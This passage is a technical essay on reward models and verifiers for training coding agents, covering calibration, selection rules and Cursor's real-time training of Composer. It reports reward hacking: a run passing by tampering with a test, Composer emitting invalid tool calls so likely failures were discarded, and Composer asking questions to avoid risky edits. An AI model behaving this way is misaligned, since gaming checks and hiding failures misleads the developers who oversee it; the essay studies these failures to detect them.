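Training with the last two verifiers led the model to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

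The audit predicted the kind of failure from three measurements: the selection error, whether the verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average, and how often scores reached their maximum in a short trial. It did not reliably predict the amount of damage. The verifier that rewarded sufficient features did harm in all ten repeat experiments, but the harm exceeded two standard errors in only seven. The models were small and the task was narrow, so for agent runs an audit is better for identifying which behaviour to watch for than for estimating how bad it will get.

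### Retraining on a different selection

Retraining can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The developer trains one reward model on the usual selection of runs and another on the same number of runs chosen differently, for example without a length limit. Both models then score the same 1,000 pairs.

Some pairs will change order by chance, so the developer also trains a third model on a fresh sample chosen under the usual rule. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the two models trained under the usual rule disagree on 80, and the models trained under different rules disagree on 150. The change of rule then probably accounts for about 70 of the 150 disagreements.

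Reading the pairs that changed order shows how the rule changed the model's preferences. If the model trained with the length limit scores the shorter run higher in 120 of those 150 pairs, the limit has probably created a preference for short runs. People still need to label a sample of these pairs, because a disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is right. Shum and colleagues trained reward models on different sources and ratios, but they compared overall accuracy and calibration, which can stay the same while many individual preferences change.

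### Why a good test score may not lead to good training

All six tests use existing runs, but training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that was rare or absent in those runs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that researchers rarely report both how well a verifier agrees with people and how much training with it helps.

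A reward model that is more accurate on a test set can be less useful in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasoned before giving a verdict and one that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. But when the judges chose between fresh stories during DPO training, the immediate judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings.

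The ratings came from a larger model that also answered immediately and was trained on Reddit votes, so it may favor some of the same responses as the immediate judges. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The result is still a good reason to compare reward models by the policies they train. It also suggests saving copies of the policy during training, since in one setting a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

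Fixing one shortcut can also shift the problem to another shortcut. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty shortened a chat model's answers as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper proves that scores on a fixed sample can't show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every item is known. It recommends optimising at least two policies against the reward model, by training or best-of-N, and tracking several features of the results.

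Best-of-N takes less compute than reinforcement learning because it doesn't train the agent. A developer can have the reward model pick the best of 32 runs for each task, then compare those runs with the average run. If the picked runs contain twice as many tool calls but succeed no more often, reinforcement learning will probably increase tool calls too.

Reward models don't have to be perfect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training language models is robust to erroneous rewards. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a verifier too coarse to tell some features apart did no harm when it still ranked explanations almost correctly. Consistent errors in one direction are more dangerous because a policy can exploit them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also reports one collapse, in which a small model's answers to health questions shrank from an average of 808 tokens at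 step 9 to about one token by step 49. A simple chart of answer length would have shown this collapse.

### Two verifiers in reinforcement learning

Shum and colleagues' two early verifiers produced similar best-of-N gains, but the one with the lower AUC made reinforcement learning collapse. That verifier's calibration error was also about three times as large.

In a simple example, four runs attempt a task and two succeed. One verifier gives the successes 0.9 and 0.8 and the failures 0.2 and 0.1. Another gives the successes 0.9 and 0.3 and the failures 0.6 and 0.2. Both verifiers give the same successful run the highest score, so they are equally good for best-of-4. But many reinforcement-learning methods make a run more likely if it scores above the task's average, which is 0.5 for both verifiers, and less likely if it scores below. With the second verifier, these methods would make the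 success that scored 0.3 less likely and the failure that scored 0.6 more likely.

Shum and colleagues then used their final reward model, SWE-RM, together with tests. Its score is between 0 and 1, and the total reward for a run was:

- tests pass: 1 + score
- run unfinished: −0.5 + score
- any other failure: score

A run that passes the tests therefore always gets at least as much reward as one that fails. The reward model ranks runs with the same test result, which gives the agent something to learn from even when every run of a task fails. But the formula can't correct a false pass. In the leap-year task, run B, which passed by tampering with the test, would get at least 1, while the honest run D would get at most 1.

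On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. The table shows the results on other benchmarks, including Terminal Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
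| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is not conclusive by itself. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same benchmark repeatedly, a single agent's scores varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for the difference between two single runs. The gain is 1.4 times that. The combined reward also came first on all four other benchmarks, which makes the gain more convincing, though repeating the training would give better evidence.

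The damage from the poorly calibrated reward model is much clearer. The agent trained with it scored 15.0 on Terminal Bench, less than half the 32.5 scored by the agent trained with the combined reward. It also scored more than 16 points below the agent trained with SWE-RM alone, which reached 31.3. This second comparison is fairer because neither agent learned from tests. Poor calibration may not be the only cause, because this reward model also had a lower AUC.

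### Using a critic to choose fine-tuning data

A reward model can also pick runs for an agent to imitate. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning on surviving code, on random segments, and on the segments that their critic scored highest. Each set had 3,673 segments, and they tested the results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks solved | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
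| None | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Critic's choice | 239 | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The critic's choice beat random selection by eight tasks, or 1.6 points. That is less than the 2.1 points expected from chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic helped. A developer would need to run each agent about 14 times on the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size, as calculated by Bjarnason and colleagues' method. Code survival beat random selection by 4.2 points, twice the variation expected from chance, which is borderline evidence of a real gain. Neither calculation includes the variation from repeating the fine-tuning.

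The critic ranked segments from different tasks against each other, so it may also have selected segments with easy requests. Picking the highest-scoring segments within each type of request would reduce this problem.

#### A test set chosen by the same rule

Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, measured the effects of selection more precisely. The seven-billion-parameter models in the study could solve almost no SWE-bench tasks, so Han measured their loss on the text of held-out runs instead of their task success. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

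Han scored successful runs for efficiency and style. The efficiency score penalised repeated errors and extra steps, while the style score favoured varied actions and use of what the tools returned. With 500 runs in the training set, choosing the highest-scoring runs lowered the loss by only 0.7% compared with random selection, while doubling the random data lowered it by 12.6%. With 2,000 runs, the advantage of choosing by score grew to a statistically significant 3.6%.

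This advantage appeared only on test runs that the same quality score had chosen:

| Test runs | Loss after training on 2,000 random runs | Loss after training on the 2,000 highest-scoring runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring tenth | 0.3871 | 0.3732 |
| Random, excluding the highest-scoring tenth | 0.3939 | 0.3943 |
| Lowest-scoring tenth | 0.4190 | 0.4269 |

Selection made the model better at predicting runs like the selected ones and slightly worse at predicting low-scoring runs. It may still have produced a better agent, since an agent shouldn't imitate bad runs, but the loss doesn't measure how good the agent is. Wang and colleagues' experiment did measure this, but with too little precision, and Han's very precise experiment measured something else.

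*The Verification Horizon* reports a more consistent benefit on large programming tasks. Training on examples chosen by an evaluating agent gave better results than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data. The agent could inspect and run the finished program, so it had more evidence than a critic that only reads the transcript.

### When discarded runs change the agent

Once training changes an agent's policy, the agent's new runs become the next pool of transcripts. The rule for selecting transcripts can then change the agent's behaviour as well as the data.

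*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-editor company Cursor trains its agent model, Composer, on real use. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests without serious regressions, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

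Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain the mechanism in detail, but a simple example shows the incentive. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds on 20% of hard tasks. A valid attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and receives no penalty. Broken calls can become more likely even if the discarded examples don't contribute to training directly, because each penalised failure lowers the probability of valid attempts at hard tasks.

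The same rule would also hide the problem. Suppose the agent at first solves 90% of 700 easy tasks and 20% of 300 hard ones, for a total of 690 out of 1,000. If it later breaks a tool call on every hard task, it solves only 630. But the developer discards the 300 hard attempts, so the recorded success rate rises from 69% to 90%.

Cursor's second problem involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never began to discourage questions. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply.

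These descriptions are Cursor's own, and the company doesn't say how often either behaviour occurred. It also reports that, in a comparison involving real users, this kind of training made edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Other selection rules could create similar incentives. Code survival labels only segments with a traceable commit, so an agent trained on it could avoid bad labels by not committing difficult work. Shum and colleagues excluded runs with broken tool calls from their reward model's training data. This may be harmless when the reward model only picks among finished runs, but a reward model never trained on broken calls may score them unpredictably during reinforcement learning.

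A developer should keep a record of every run that starts, including those excluded from training, and track the exclusion rate separately for easy and hard tasks. Real outages should cause exclusions at similar rates in both groups. If exclusions rise mainly on hard tasks after an update, the agent may be learning to get its failures excluded.

### When to collect new data

*The Verification Horizon* describes a repeating cycle in which a verifier helps the policy improve until the policy finds ways to exploit it, and further progress requires a better verifier. Cursor avoids some of this by collecting data from the current version of Composer before each update. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

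Most developers can't renew their labels every five hours. If it takes a week to learn whether code survived, and a new version of the agent appears every five hours, the label describes an agent more than 30 versions old. Agents that work in the background for hours also get feedback less often, although Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because the user judges a complete result.

Developers can check a reward model by having people judge whether 100 random runs from the latest policy succeeded, then comparing the results with the model's scores. Suppose the average score is 0.80, but only 65 runs succeed. The standard error is about five points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should stop training on those scores and collect new comparisons.

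Other changes also call for new data:

- The reward keeps rising while success on held-out tasks stays level or falls.
- The number of steps, tool calls, questions or excluded runs changes sharply.
- The agent gets a new base model or new tools.
- Users start giving it a type of work that was rare in the training data.

Most of the new comparisons should come from the current policy. A random sample of its runs shows how well the scores work overall, and extra runs from the highest-scoring ones show what the policy is likely to do more often. The earlier advice to store selection probabilities and keep older failures also applies.
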